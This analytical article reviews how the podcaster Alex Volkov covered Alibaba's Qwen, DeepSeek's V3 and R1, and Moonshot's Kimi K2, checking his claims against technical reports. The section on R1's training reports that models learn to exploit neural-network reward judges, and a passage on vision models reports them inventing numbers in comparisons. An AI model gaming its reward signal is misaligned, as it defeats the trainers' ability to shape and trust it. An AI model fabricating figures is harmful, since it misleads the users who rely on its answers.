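# Alex Volkov on Chinese Open Models: Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi

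## Alex Volkov, ThursdAI and the Qwen releases of 2024

Alex Volkov is the founder and host of ThursdAI, a weekly live show, podcast and newsletter about AI. He works as an "AI evangelist" at Weights & Biases, which sells software to AI developers and is now owned by the cloud provider CoreWeave. Since 2024 he has reported, usually with enthusiasm, on models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download. Most of that coverage is about three families: Qwen, from the e-commerce and cloud group Alibaba; the models of DeepSeek, which grew out of a quantitative trading firm; and Kimi, from the start-up Moonshot. Because he publishes every week and seldom waits for opinion to settle, his archive is a fair record of how English-speaking developers saw these models when they came out.

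Volkov came to AI from outside research. In the podcast interview *Becoming an AI Evangelist* (Volkov and Brinkmann, 2024), he describes being born in Ukraine, spending most of his adult life in Israel and then moving to Denver. He worked for a decade at one financial-technology start-up, which eventually laid him off. He is self-taught and, by his own account, bad at maths. In late 2022 he built a bot that added translated subtitles to videos posted on Twitter, and turned it into a one-man company.

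OpenAI released GPT-4 on Tuesday, 14 March 2023, though Volkov remembers it as a Thursday. He and a friend, Travis, opened a live audio room on Twitter to talk about the model, and came back the next Thursday and the one after. Travis left to start a company, Volkov carried on, and listeners persuaded him to start a podcast that summer. Weights & Biases then hired him because of the show. In his announcement, *Big Career News!*, he promised that ThursdAI would continue with "stronger backing", and by March 2024 he was describing it as part of the company.

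An episode usually runs for an hour and a half or more. The show was audio only until the end of October 2024, when Volkov added video. He goes through the week's news by category, with downloadable language models near the top and a segment for his employer, "This Week's Buzz", around the middle. The regular panel includes Wolfram Ravenwolf, Nisten Tahiraj, Yam Peleg and a commentator known as LDJ. People from the labs come on to present their own releases, and Volkov has a breaking-news button for news that arrives during the broadcast. Afterwards he sends out a newsletter with links, written in the first person.

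### Some vocabulary

A model has *open weights* if anyone can download and run its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training. Strictly, it is *open source* only if its licence also lets anyone use, change and share it. In August 2025 the Canadian company Cohere released a reasoning model that anyone could download, but commercial use required a separate agreement, so the model had open weights without being open source. Volkov uses the terms loosely. When he introduced an Alibaba model on the *ThursdAI* show in November 2024, he called it open source, "or sorry, open weights", and his newsletter that day used both terms.

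A *mixture of experts* is a model split into many sub-networks, only a few of which process each token (a word fragment). The parameters used for each token are called the *active parameters*. Aria, a model from Rhymes AI, has 25.3 billion parameters, of which 3.9 billion are active. Each token therefore takes about as much computing as it would in a model with 4 billion parameters, but the machine still has to hold all 25 billion in memory.

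*Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first one most people encountered, during the ThursdAI broadcast of 12 September 2024. It did much better than earlier models on competition maths, and its results improved further when it had more time.

The *token price* is what a provider charges per million tokens, with separate rates for text the model reads and text it writes. In the *ThursdAI* of 7 August 2025, Volkov gave GPT-5's rates as $1.25 and $10, compared with $15 and $75 for Anthropic's Claude Opus. Reasoning models write a lot of text, so they can still be expensive to use when the token price is low.

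### How he judges a release

On release day the developer's own benchmark scores are often almost the only evidence available, and Volkov reports them, though he knows their weaknesses. In the interview with Brinkmann he described laboratories competing over 1.7 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and open models that beat GPT-4 on one task while GPT-4 stayed near the top on all tasks. He preferred the LMSys leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote, and what he called the "vibe check", the pooled impressions of people on Reddit and elsewhere. He admitted that nobody really knows why one model passes the vibe check and another fails. By November 2024 he was also passing on complaints about the leaderboard. Google and OpenAI had traded first place within days, and Volkov cited an analysis by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which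 the new ChatGPT version had got worse at maths and coding while it climbed the leaderboard.

The panelists also test models themselves. When Nvidia published scores in October 2024 that suggested its Nemotron 70B could beat GPT-4 and Claude 3.5, Tahiraj ran his own tests and found "a pretty good model to use", well short of what Nvidia had implied. By mid-2025 Ravenwolf was running new models through MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and Tahiraj was using a set of medical questions. The results are theirs, not Volkov's, and the newsletters report the conclusions with very little about how the two men ran the tests. Sometimes the panel tries a model on air. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 during a show in May 2026, they asked it to build "the most amazing website ever", liked the result and, according to Volkov's *ThursdAI* account, agreed that people should wait a few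 days before trusting their first impressions.

He also relies on people whose taste he trusts, with mixed results. In August 2025 he told readers that his first try of GPT-5 had gone badly, but sent them to friends with early access who were raving about it. He was right to defer to them. A week later he explained that his bad experience was partly due to a fault in OpenAI's routing system, which had been giving him the weaker version of the model.

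On 5 September 2024 Volkov announced that two "friends of the pod", Matt Shumer and Sahil Chaudhary, had retrained Meta's Llama 3.1 70B into a model, Reflection, that would outperform Claude 3.5 Sonnet while running on a home machine. He warned that the comparison was uneven, since Reflection had self-checking steps built in and Claude had run without them. But nobody could reproduce the scores. The following week Volkov called the claims false and said of his own part, "I often have to rely on the reputation of my sources". He added that this is easier with big, established companies, which is probably true and partly explains how he treated Alibaba.

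Volkov considers price last, and he can be too enthusiastic about low prices. When Google cut the price of its small Gemini Flash 8B to three cents per million tokens, or one cent for text it had already processed, he wrote that this "basically turns intelligence free".

### The employer and the wording

Weights & Biases sells Weave, a tool for logging and testing applications built on language models, and the newsletter advertises it. In the edition of 12 December 2024, which led with Google's Gemini 2.0, Volkov asked readers who wanted to switch to the new model how they would know that their application had not got worse, and recommended Weave for checking. In 2024 this gave Volkov an incentive to promote new models in general, since developers need to run tests whether they move to Qwen or Gemini. The incentive became more specific in July 2025, when the company was selling hosted access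 to open models, including Chinese ones, and Volkov had a say in which it offered. The panel also has some connection to the business. In May 2026 Volkov told readers that they could meet Ravenwolf at the CoreWeave booth at a conference in Vienna.

Volkov may not have written every sentence of the newsletter himself. In August 2025 he described a "very much honed prompt" that he uses to give a model his earlier drafts and ask for help writing the next one in his tone. GPT-5 failed at this "spectacularly", while OpenAI's older o3 came fairly close. The 14 August edition opens with an introduction that he labels as GPT-5's work. He may well have used models this way earlier. In October 2024 he complained that Gemini still could not write a decent draft from a show, and an edition that December quotes "Alex Volkov (host of ThursdAI)" in the third person, which is hard to explain if he wrote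 it himself. A superlative in the newsletter is therefore safe evidence of what he was willing to publish, but weaker evidence of the words he would have chosen. Transcripts of the live show are better evidence of his wording, although they garble names.

### Qwen2, announced on the show

On 6 June 2024, Junyang (Justin) Lin came on ThursdAI to announce Alibaba's Qwen2, a suite of five models ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The main claim, which Volkov put in the headline *Qwen2 Beats Llama-3!*, was that the largest model outscored Meta's Llama 3 70B, until then the leading open model, on most benchmarks. He called it a new state of the art.

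The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models could take in up to 128,000 tokens. Lin explained that the team had stopped there because longer training texts are hard to find. Volkov highlighted the gains in code and maths and the training in 27 additional languages. He was also struck that an outside group, Eric Hartford's Cognitive Computations, had a retrained version ready on launch day. Lin said his colleagues did not know how the group had managed it.

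Volkov expresses no real reservations in the newsletter. He notes that every size except the 72B came under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, which he considers good news for users around the world. He does not dwell on the exception, though the 72B was the model that had beaten Llama. He also reports no outside test of Alibaba's scores, so readers had only the developers' word for the headline claim.

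### Qwen2.5 and a better class of evidence

The September release was much bigger, and the praise for it was better supported this time. Qwen2.5 came in seven sizes, again from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with separate versions for code and maths. Alibaba had trained it on 18 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama 3.1. Lin told the show on 19 September that Alibaba had made the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models because users had asked for them, even though "we do not have enough GPUs to train the models". Alibaba also released the weights of its largest vision model, Qwen2-VL 72B, which it had previously withheld.

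Tahiraj had already been using the 32B on his own documents and code, and found it "really practical". He also got the smallest coding model running on a four-year-old phone. During the show, an update from ZeroEval, a leaderboard run outside Alibaba, placed the 72B above Mistral Large, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash. Volkov declared the Qwen2.5 models "the absolute kings" of open-source language models, a defensible claim about the open models of that month.

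He overstated the case for the coding version, which the same newsletter calls the best coding model "that you can use", without limiting the claim to open models. This conflicts with his report a few paragraphs later that OpenAI's o1-preview had just taken first place across the board on the LMSys leaderboard, with large gains in coding. He made a narrower claim about the larger coder, a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in November, billing it as the best in open-source coding. He also called it "Sonnet @ home", meaning that a person could now run something like Claude 3.5 Sonnet on their own hardware.

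By then Volkov was using Qwen as the standard for judging other companies' models. He pointed out that Meta's smallest Llama 3.2 models lost to Qwen2.5 3B on many benchmarks. He also remarked that Nvidia had claimed records for a vision model without comparing it to Qwen2-VL, and that Mistral had left Qwen out of its charts for two small models in October. When Mistral released a large vision model in November and community members made the same complaint, Volkov compared it with Qwen's himself. Each model's answer rated the other model higher and included some made-up numbers. This was about the only unflattering thing Volkov reported about a Qwen model that autumn, and he told it as a joke.

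### A friend of the pod

In June 2024 Volkov introduced Lin as "a friend of the pod, a frequent co-host", and in November Lin was still "our friend and co-host". Listeners heard a developer from a leading Chinese laboratory explain week to week why a model had the sizes and limits it had, which they could hardly have got elsewhere in English. Lin still kept his employer's secrets. On 21 November, just after DeepSeek had shown a reasoning model but not yet released its weights, Volkov asked him whether Qwen was working on one. Lin could not say, and Qwen's came out a week later.

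Any harm the friendship did to the coverage is harder to document, because it would consist mostly of questions that nobody asked. The newsletters on Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 don't discuss where the trillions of tokens came from or how the models respond on subjects that the Chinese government censors, though someone may have raised this on air. Nvidia had nobody on the panel, and its claims were tested and marked down within days of release, while in June the maker of Qwen2 was present almost as a colleague. However, Volkov is warm towards nearly every laboratory that sends him a guest, including American and French ones, and nothing in the 2024 editions suggests that he went easier on Alibaba because of where it is based. He extended the same sort of trust to Shumer and Chaudhary, who were also friends of the pod, and on the day of a launch his readers had no way to tell whether a friend's claims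 would prove reliable.

### QwQ and QvQ

The model that Lin could not discuss was QwQ-32B-Preview, and he returned to present it on the Thanksgiving show of 28 November. He explained that the name is pronounced like "quill" and that the team chose the letters partly because they look funny. Volkov called it the first reasoning model with open weights "that you can run on your machine". He wrote that it beat a model of 405 billion parameters, more than twelve times its size, and came close to o1 "on some metrics". That phrase limits the claim, and Alibaba itself labelled the model a preview. But it was a holiday and Volkov wanted to get to dinner, and the newsletter has no test results from the panel and no account of where QwQ fell short.

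QvQ followed in the last week of December. It had 72 billion parameters, was again released as a preview, and applied the same step-by-step method to pictures. Volkov found it "really fun to see it think about an image" and gave no scores. He had little time for it on the 26 December show, which ran to three hours, because DeepSeek had released V3 that morning.

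## DeepSeek V3 and R1, November 2024 to January 2025

In November, five weeks before V3, DeepSeek had put a preview of a reasoning model, R1-Lite, on its website. Volkov suggested in his newsletter of 21 November that "the real interesting news may be coming from the Chinese whale", a reference to DeepSeek's logo. He liked that users could read the model's reasoning, whereas OpenAI showed only a summary of o1's reasoning, written by another model. Like o1, R1-Lite did better on hard questions when it had more time, and he called this a "very important confirmation" of a new scaling law.

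Volkov wrote that R1-Lite beat o1 on AIME, a US school maths competition, and on other benchmarks. *Reasoning Revealed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, put it roughly level with o1-preview on several maths and problem-solving tests. The full o1 did not come out until 5 December, so outsiders could only compare R1-Lite with the preview. Volkov also told readers that DeepSeek had confirmed an open release, but a week later he said on air that maybe it would come and maybe it wouldn't. DeepSeek had promised an open release without giving a licence or a date.

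### V3 against Claude

On 26 December Volkov called V3 the top open-model news for the week, "and honestly maybe for the past month". He described it as a frontier-level model with open weights, made for about $6 million. It beat Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on most benchmarks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on several, but he judged it "not all the way beating Claude yet". ThursdAI nonetheless titled the episode *OpenAI o3 & o3 mini, DeepSeek v3 658B beating Claude* (2024).

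DeepSeek's own results support the text rather than the headline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) shows V3 leading on competition programming but scoring slightly below Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering tasks. V3 also trails both Claude and GPT-4o on factual questions in English, though it beats them on those in Chinese.

Volkov found the low price for this performance "just absurd". He warned that DeepSeek would raise its prices in February, and was amused that it had swapped the new model into its service without telling anyone. Even after the rise, according to Kent Clark Center's *Coal, AI & Jevons*, V3 would cost less than a tenth of what Anthropic charged for Claude. The same article quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who called this a dramatic twist in the price war "if the models are indeed of equivalent quality". The models were close in quality, so the praise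 was fair. But hardly anyone could run V3 at home, since Volkov reckoned that it needed eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, none of which he had himself.

### Where the $6 million comes from

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. In each expert layer, a router scores 256 sub-networks, or experts, on how well they suit the current token and sends the token to the best eight. One more expert handles every token. Volkov correctly described this as "8+1". He gave the total size as 658 billion parameters, about 2 per cent below the 671 billion in the technical report, but the error doesn't affect anything else he wrote. He correctly gave the number of active parameters as 37 billion, which *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on merging DeepSeek's models, calculates as about one eighteenth of the total.

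A design like this saves money only if the router spreads the work across the experts. If it keeps choosing the same few, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for imbalance to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small bias to each expert's score. After each training step, it lowers the bias for experts that received too many tokens and raises it for those that received too few. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much weight their outputs get.

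DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take up less memory, and scheduled the work so that chips kept calculating while data moved between them. This mattered because DeepSeek was using about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market that, as Volkov explained, has less bandwidth.

The cost figure is a multiplication. DeepSeek counted the hours its chips ran and assumed that renting an H800 costs $2 an hour.

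| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context to 128,000 tokens | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report adds that this figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. Because the figure is a rental rate multiplied by hours, it also leaves out salaries and is not what a company would spend to buy 2,048 chips outright. In the last stage, DeepSeek trained V3 partly on the outputs of an R1-series model. Volkov picked this out as his highlight of the release. The five thousand hours counted for that stage can hardly include the work of building the R1-series model.

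DeepSeek's reported figure of 2.8 million GPU-hours for V3 is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied general scaling formulas to V3's size and training data and estimated about 2.5 million. The paper's dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computing. It concludes that V3 follows the earlier scaling laws.

Volkov also wrote that V3 was "15x cheaper" than Llama 3.1 405B, without showing how he got that figure. The computing needed for training grows roughly with the active parameters multiplied by the training tokens. Llama is a dense model, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains, so all 405 billion parameters are active for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to about 11 times the computing used for V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from V3 having only 37 billion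 active parameters, since the two models were trained on almost the same amount of text. For V3 to be 15 times cheaper in dollars, Meta's chips would have had to cost around $2.70 an hour.

By the same accounting, Llama's final training run would have cost about $60 million, which is the fair comparison for DeepSeek's $5.6 million. A month later, many people were comparing the $5.6 million with the entire budgets of American AI companies.

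### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two large models. The first, R1-Zero, started from V3-Base, which is V3 before post-training. DeepSeek skipped the usual step of training the base model on many worked examples written by people and went straight to reinforcement learning. It asked the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, and rewarded it for following the format and getting the answer right. A program could check the answers by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against test cases. DeepSeek avoided a second neural network as the judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges.

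For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and DeepSeek scored each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If four of the sixteen answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct answer therefore gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. When all sixteen are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. A cap limits how far a single update can move the model, and a penalty keeps it near a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

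R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent over 10,400 training steps, and reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. Its responses grew steadily longer without anyone asking for length. At one point the model suddenly used the word "wait" more often, as it began pausing to recheck its work. DeepSeek called this an "aha moment", and LDJ brought it up on the show.

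R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of reasoning. For R1, DeepSeek first trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, then ran reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. That reward slightly reduced accuracy. DeepSeek then trained the model on selected examples, including ordinary writing, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. This round did use neural judges for helpfulness and safety, but only in the final 400 of its 1,700 steps, because the model learned to exploit them when trained with them for longer.

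Finally, DeepSeek distilled R1 by having it write out solutions and training smaller existing models on them, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama. In *The State Of LLMs 2025*, Raschka, who writes about machine learning, called it "a really big deal" that reinforcement learning alone could bring out this sort of behaviour.

### The first verdict, 23 January

Volkov covered the release in ThursdAI's *DeepSeek R1 is HERE, OpenAI Operator Agent, $500B AI manhattan project* (2025). "Open source AI has never been as hot as this week", he said on the show. The term "open source" was fairly apt this time, because DeepSeek had published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Tahiraj compared the licence to "a jailbreak to the whole legal system".

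Despite his talk of supernovas and bombs, his judgement of R1 was moderate. He described it as competitive with o1-preview and o1-mini, and close to the full o1 in some areas. He was more excited by the smallest distilled model, which has 1.5 billion parameters and scored 28.9 per cent on AIME, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. His December newsletter had put GPT-4o at 13.4 per cent. He called the result "absolutely insane". It was remarkable, but neither GPT-4o nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a reasoning model, and the win was in maths, as he specified each time. He also listed one of the Llama versions as 72B, though Meta's model has 70 billion parameters.

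Volkov's claim that R1 was "50x cheaper than o1" doesn't follow from the prices printed beside it. He listed R1 at $0.14 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens, against $15 and $60 for o1. That makes R1 about 107 times cheaper for input and 27 times cheaper for output. The overall difference is 50 times only if there are about six input tokens for each output token, and reasoning models write a great deal. When Volkov sent R1 the single word "hey", it wrote five paragraphs of deliberation about how to reply, which a user on X called "Woody Allen-level" neurotic. For an ordinary question and answer, the better estimate is that R1 was 27 times cheaper, which is still a huge difference.

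He also wrote that top-tier reasoning was now within reach of "anyone with a Mac and a dream". The full R1 is as big as V3, so no ordinary Mac could hold it. He was running the distilled 32B version on his MacBook at about 5 tokens a second. Georgi Gerganov, who wrote the popular llama.cpp software for running models at home, posted a snippet that roughly doubled the speed by having a small model draft tokens for the larger one to check.

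This kind of tinkering took up much of the coverage. Pietro Schirano came on to explain how he fed R1's reasoning to weaker models, which then gave better answers. Someone else made R1 keep thinking by putting "Wait, but" in place of the marker that ends its reasoning. None of this was possible with o1, whose reasoning OpenAI kept hidden. These experiments are the best support in the newsletter for Volkov's enthusiasm about open release.

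### The market fall and the arguments about it

On Monday, 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent, the Nasdaq 3 per cent and the S&P 500 1.5 per cent, according to Fortune (2025). Sherwood News' *Jevons Paradox is the latest jargon you need to know* put Nvidia's loss at nearly $600 billion. Nusca (2025) reported in *DeepSeek* that it was the largest one-day loss by any company in US history. DeepSeek's app had meanwhile reached the top of Apple's US App Store. Investors feared that cheap models would reduce demand for expensive chips.

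Volkov discussed this three days later in ThursdAI's *DeepSeek vs. Nasdaq, R1 everywhere, Qwen Max & Video, Open Source SUNO* (2025). "My mom knows about DeepSeek", he joked. He gave the loss as $560 billion, which was a little low, and called the fall "short-lived", which was premature. AI News' *not much happened today* (2025) put Nvidia's gain on the Tuesday at about 8 per cent, which left the stock roughly 10 per cent below the previous Friday's close.

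When Volkov discussed R1, he repeated the $5.5 million figure without reminding readers that it was for V3 and covered only the final run. He had reported it himself on 26 December, a month before the panic, so he could have pointed out that it was old news. He mentioned that some people doubted the figure, and he grouped the idea that it was a "PsyOp" with the conspiracy theories. The later check against scaling formulas supports him there. But he did not say whether investors were right about what the figure meant for chip demand. After complaining of "so many bad takes", he defended R1's quality, calling it "an incredible model" that already powered several products and was pushing everyone else to compete.

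Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more sceptical. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published that Wednesday, Amodei (2025) wrote that V3 was "not a unique breakthrough" and did not fundamentally change the economics of language models. He saw it as an expected step in an ongoing fall in costs. NBC DFW quoted him as saying that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers "themselves as adversaries", but that they answered to an authoritarian government, and that this made controls on chip exports more important than ever.

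Volkov summarised the argument for export controls in Amodei's essay fairly but left out its claim about costs, which was the part most relevant to the market panic. He introduced the essay straight after noting doubts about the $5.5 million figure, which could suggest that Amodei thought the figure was false. In the passage on V3, Amodei was disputing its significance. Amodei had an obvious interest, since Anthropic sells a competing model, but the arithmetic mostly supports him. V3's saving over Llama comes largely from a known type of architecture, and its training hours are about what the formulas predict. This does little to weaken Volkov's praise for R1, which rested on what people could now do with an open reasoning model.

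Volkov gives no opinion of his own on export controls in his newsletter, though other people were arguing about them that week. Fortune (2025) cited the law professor Angela Zhang, who thought the restrictions had inadvertently pushed Chinese companies to innovate. It also suggested that cheaper AI might increase demand for chips, because people use more of a thing when it becomes more efficient. Volkov came closest to discussing the rivalry between the US and China when he remarked that Microsoft had quickly added R1 to its Azure cloud service. He took this as proof that companies wanted the model's reasoning "no matter where it originated".

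OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs. Volkov asked whether this was "hypocrisy or fair game" and relayed the panel's view that the point was perhaps moot because "everyone trains on everything". That addresses the hypocrisy but not the cost, since a company that learns from a competitor's model gets the benefit of some of the competitor's spending for free. DeepSeek said R1-Zero learned to reason from checkable answers and needed no one else's reasoning, but V3-Base could still have been trained earlier on text from OpenAI's models. Volkov also remarked that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had used the word "distillation" somewhat incorrectly, but he did not explain how.

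Volkov was annoyed with officials who confused DeepSeek's phone app with its open models. The difference matters for privacy because the app sends what people type to DeepSeek, while someone who runs the weights on their own computer sends nothing. It matters less for censorship, because any refusals that come from training are in the weights too. Volkov did not develop the point, and he did not comment on user data or censorship in his written coverage of DeepSeek that week. The panel may have discussed them during the show, which ran for nearly two hours. The press had covered the censorship by 10 February, when Johnson (2025) published an episode of the WBUR podcast *Endless Thread* about DeepSeek and ChatGPT. The show notes cited reports from Bloomberg and CNN on what DeepSeek's chatbot would not discuss.

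## Kimi K2, Qwen3 and China's lead in open models, February to August 2025

In April 2025, three months after the R1 shock, Alibaba released Qwen3, a family of models ranging from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), the main novelty was that the same model could work with or without reasoning, so users could choose between a quick answer and a long deliberation. In Alibaba's own tests, which DeepLearning.AI summarised in *Qwen3 Takes On DeepSeek-R1*, the largest model beat o1, R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at coding but lost to OpenAI's o4-mini. Volkov compared other open models with Qwen3, as he had with Qwen2.5. In early July he praised a small model from the American company Hugging Face partly because it "challenges Qwen-3". By the end of that month he was also reporting complaints that Qwen3's two modes "sometimes had conflicts".

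On 10 July he said that the West had caught up with the Chinese open models from the week before. Moonshot released Kimi K2 the next day.

### A trillion parameters and a new optimizer

Volkov wrote on 17 July that K2 might be the most significant open-source release "since... well, maybe ever?" and that it made DeepSeek's release look like "a warm-up act". Chen reported in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market* that Moonshot had released two versions, one ready for chat and work with software tools, and the other a base model for people who wanted to do their own training.

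Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), describes a model with an architecture similar to DeepSeek V3's. K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters and 384 experts, compared with V3's 256, but it keeps V3's "8+1" arrangement for each token. That leaves about 32 billion active parameters, slightly fewer than in V3. Moonshot had found in small trials that adding experts improved a model even when the number in use stayed the same. It also halved the number of attention heads, the parts of the model that relate tokens to one another, from 128 to 64. Keeping all 128 would have increased the computing needed for a 128,000-token text by 83 per cent, and in trials the extra heads had reduced the model's error by only about 1 per cent. Multiplying active parameters by training tokens, as for V3 and Llama, suggests that K2 took about 8 per cent less computing to train than V3.

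Volkov was especially taken with the optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers use AdamW, which adjusts each weight separately. Muon works on a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the update so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports that Muon needs significantly fewer training steps than AdamW.

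Attention heads score pairs of tokens by multiplying a "query" from one by a "key" from the other. In large models trained with Muon, these scores can grow out of control. In Moonshot's trial with a 53-billion-parameter model they passed 1,000, which is high enough to make training unstable. MuonClip, Moonshot's version of Muon, checks the scores after each training step. If a head's highest score is above 100, it shrinks the head's query and key weights to bring the score back down. In the simplest case, it corrects a score of 400 by halving both sets of weights, which cuts the score to 100. During K2's training the scores soon reached the limit of 100, then settled below it after roughly 30 per cent of the run.

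Moonshot trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a single loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can ruin a run. Volkov quoted Yam Peleg's remark that claiming to have beaten AdamW is like claiming to have cured cancer, and added that Moonshot had "just delivered". The smooth curve shows that the clipping worked, but not that Muon is better than AdamW, because DeepSeek had trained V3 with AdamW and reported no irrecoverable spikes either. The better evidence comes from Moonshot's earlier experiments on a smaller model, where Muon clearly outperformed AdamW with the same amount of compute. Volkov's excitement about the method has held up well. Other developers have since adopted it, and *Motif 3* (2026) reports training with Muon and Moonshot's clipping.

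### Better than Claude, five times cheaper and "actually open"

K2 scored 65.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which measures how many real, human-checked software issues a model can fix. Volkov stressed that it did so without reasoning and at a low price. Skipping reasoning also saves customers money, since they pay for reasoning tokens too. K2 still worked in several steps to get that score, using an editor and a command line. When it had to produce a single patch without them, it scored 51.8 per cent.

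He also wrote that K2 "beats Claude Sonnet (and almost everything else)" on this test. If he meant Claude Sonnet 4, the current version at the time, K2 did not beat it in Moonshot's own table.

| Test (per cent solved) | Kimi K2 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, with tools, one attempt | 65.8 | 72.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, with tools, several attempts | 71.6 | 80.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, single patch without tools | 51.8 | 50.2 |
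| SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.3 | 51.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6, competition programming | 53.7 | 48.5 |

Moonshot took Sonnet's scores for the first two rows from Anthropic, so the conditions may have differed, but a gap of seven points is large. Volkov may have had an older Sonnet in mind. In Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert mentions that many people were comparing K2 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more modest claim, that K2 was the best open model, had plenty of support. Lambert thought it was the best "by a clear margin", and on 17 July K2 ranked first among open models and fifth overall on the LMSys leaderboard, after about 3,000 votes. K2 also came top of Sam Paech's creative writing benchmark, which was unusual for an open model.

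Volkov said that K2 was "5x cheaper than proprietary alternatives" but didn't say which ones. That was about right for Claude Sonnet 4, for which Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Moonshot charged $0.60 and $2.50 for K2. K2 was at least 25 times cheaper than Claude Opus, which cost $15 and $75. The saving was smaller on the service run by Volkov's employer, where he reckoned that $2 of free credit would buy about 500,000 tokens. At $4 per million, that was roughly a quarter of Sonnet's output price.

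The third claim was that K2's modified MIT licence was "actually open!" Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, had already disagreed on the day of release, calling the model "open weights but not open source". Moonshot had added a condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2". Lambert found the clause annoying but easy to comply with, and agreed that such terms conflict with open-source principles. Willison is right about the definition, but in practice the clause only requires very large companies to display the model's name, so Volkov's readers could use K2 much as they used R1.

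He also reused an old phrase, calling K2 "Sonnet at home", this time adding "if you have the hardware". K2's files take up 959 gigabytes. Willison relayed a report from the developer Awni Hannun, who had a compressed version running on two Mac Studio-class machines with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

### Qwen separates thinking from answering

K2's record on SWE-bench lasted less than two weeks. On 24 July Junyang Lin returned to the show to present Alibaba's new models, in an episode Volkov billed as "Qwen-mas in July". The first was an update to the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 that dropped the hybrid design from April. Alibaba would now train separate models to answer directly and to reason.

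The newsletter quotes Lin as saying that the team decided this after talking with the community, to "get the best quality possible". The quotation closely matches a post Alibaba published on X three days earlier, which ActuIA's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 and breaks away from hybrid reasoning* reproduces. Lin may have repeated the company's wording on air, or the newsletter may have taken it from the post.

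Lin later gave a fuller explanation in an essay that gmagazine summarises. Developers reward a direct-answer model for being brief and quick, and a reasoning model for using more tokens on hard problems. If they mix the two kinds of training carelessly, the reasoning becomes bloated and the direct answers less crisp. Lin thought the problem was mainly in the training data. gu-log's *From 'Thinking' to 'Doing'* (2026) reads the essay as an admission that Qwen3 had not fully got the merger right.

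The separate direct-answer model was much better than its predecessor. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 77.5 per cent, up from 62.9. Willison had seen no independent results when he wrote about the release, but by Thursday the panel had some. The model scored higher than any other open-weight model Ravenwolf had tested on MMLU-Pro, and Tahiraj found the same with his medical questions. This is better evidence than Volkov had for Qwen2 a year earlier. But he reported the developer's numbers carelessly. The newsletter gives the model 70 per cent on the coding test LiveCodeBench in one paragraph and 51.8 in another.

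The bigger news was Qwen3-Coder, with 480 billion parameters, 35 billion of them active. According to Qwen's announcement, it trained on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70 per cent of them code. Alibaba then used reinforcement learning on tasks that are "hard to solve, easy to verify", where a program can check the model's code by running automatically generated tests. Next, it had the model work on longer software problems in 20,000 separate environments at once. Lin explained on the show that in each environment the model wrote code, saw what happened when it ran, and received a reward that shaped its next attempts.

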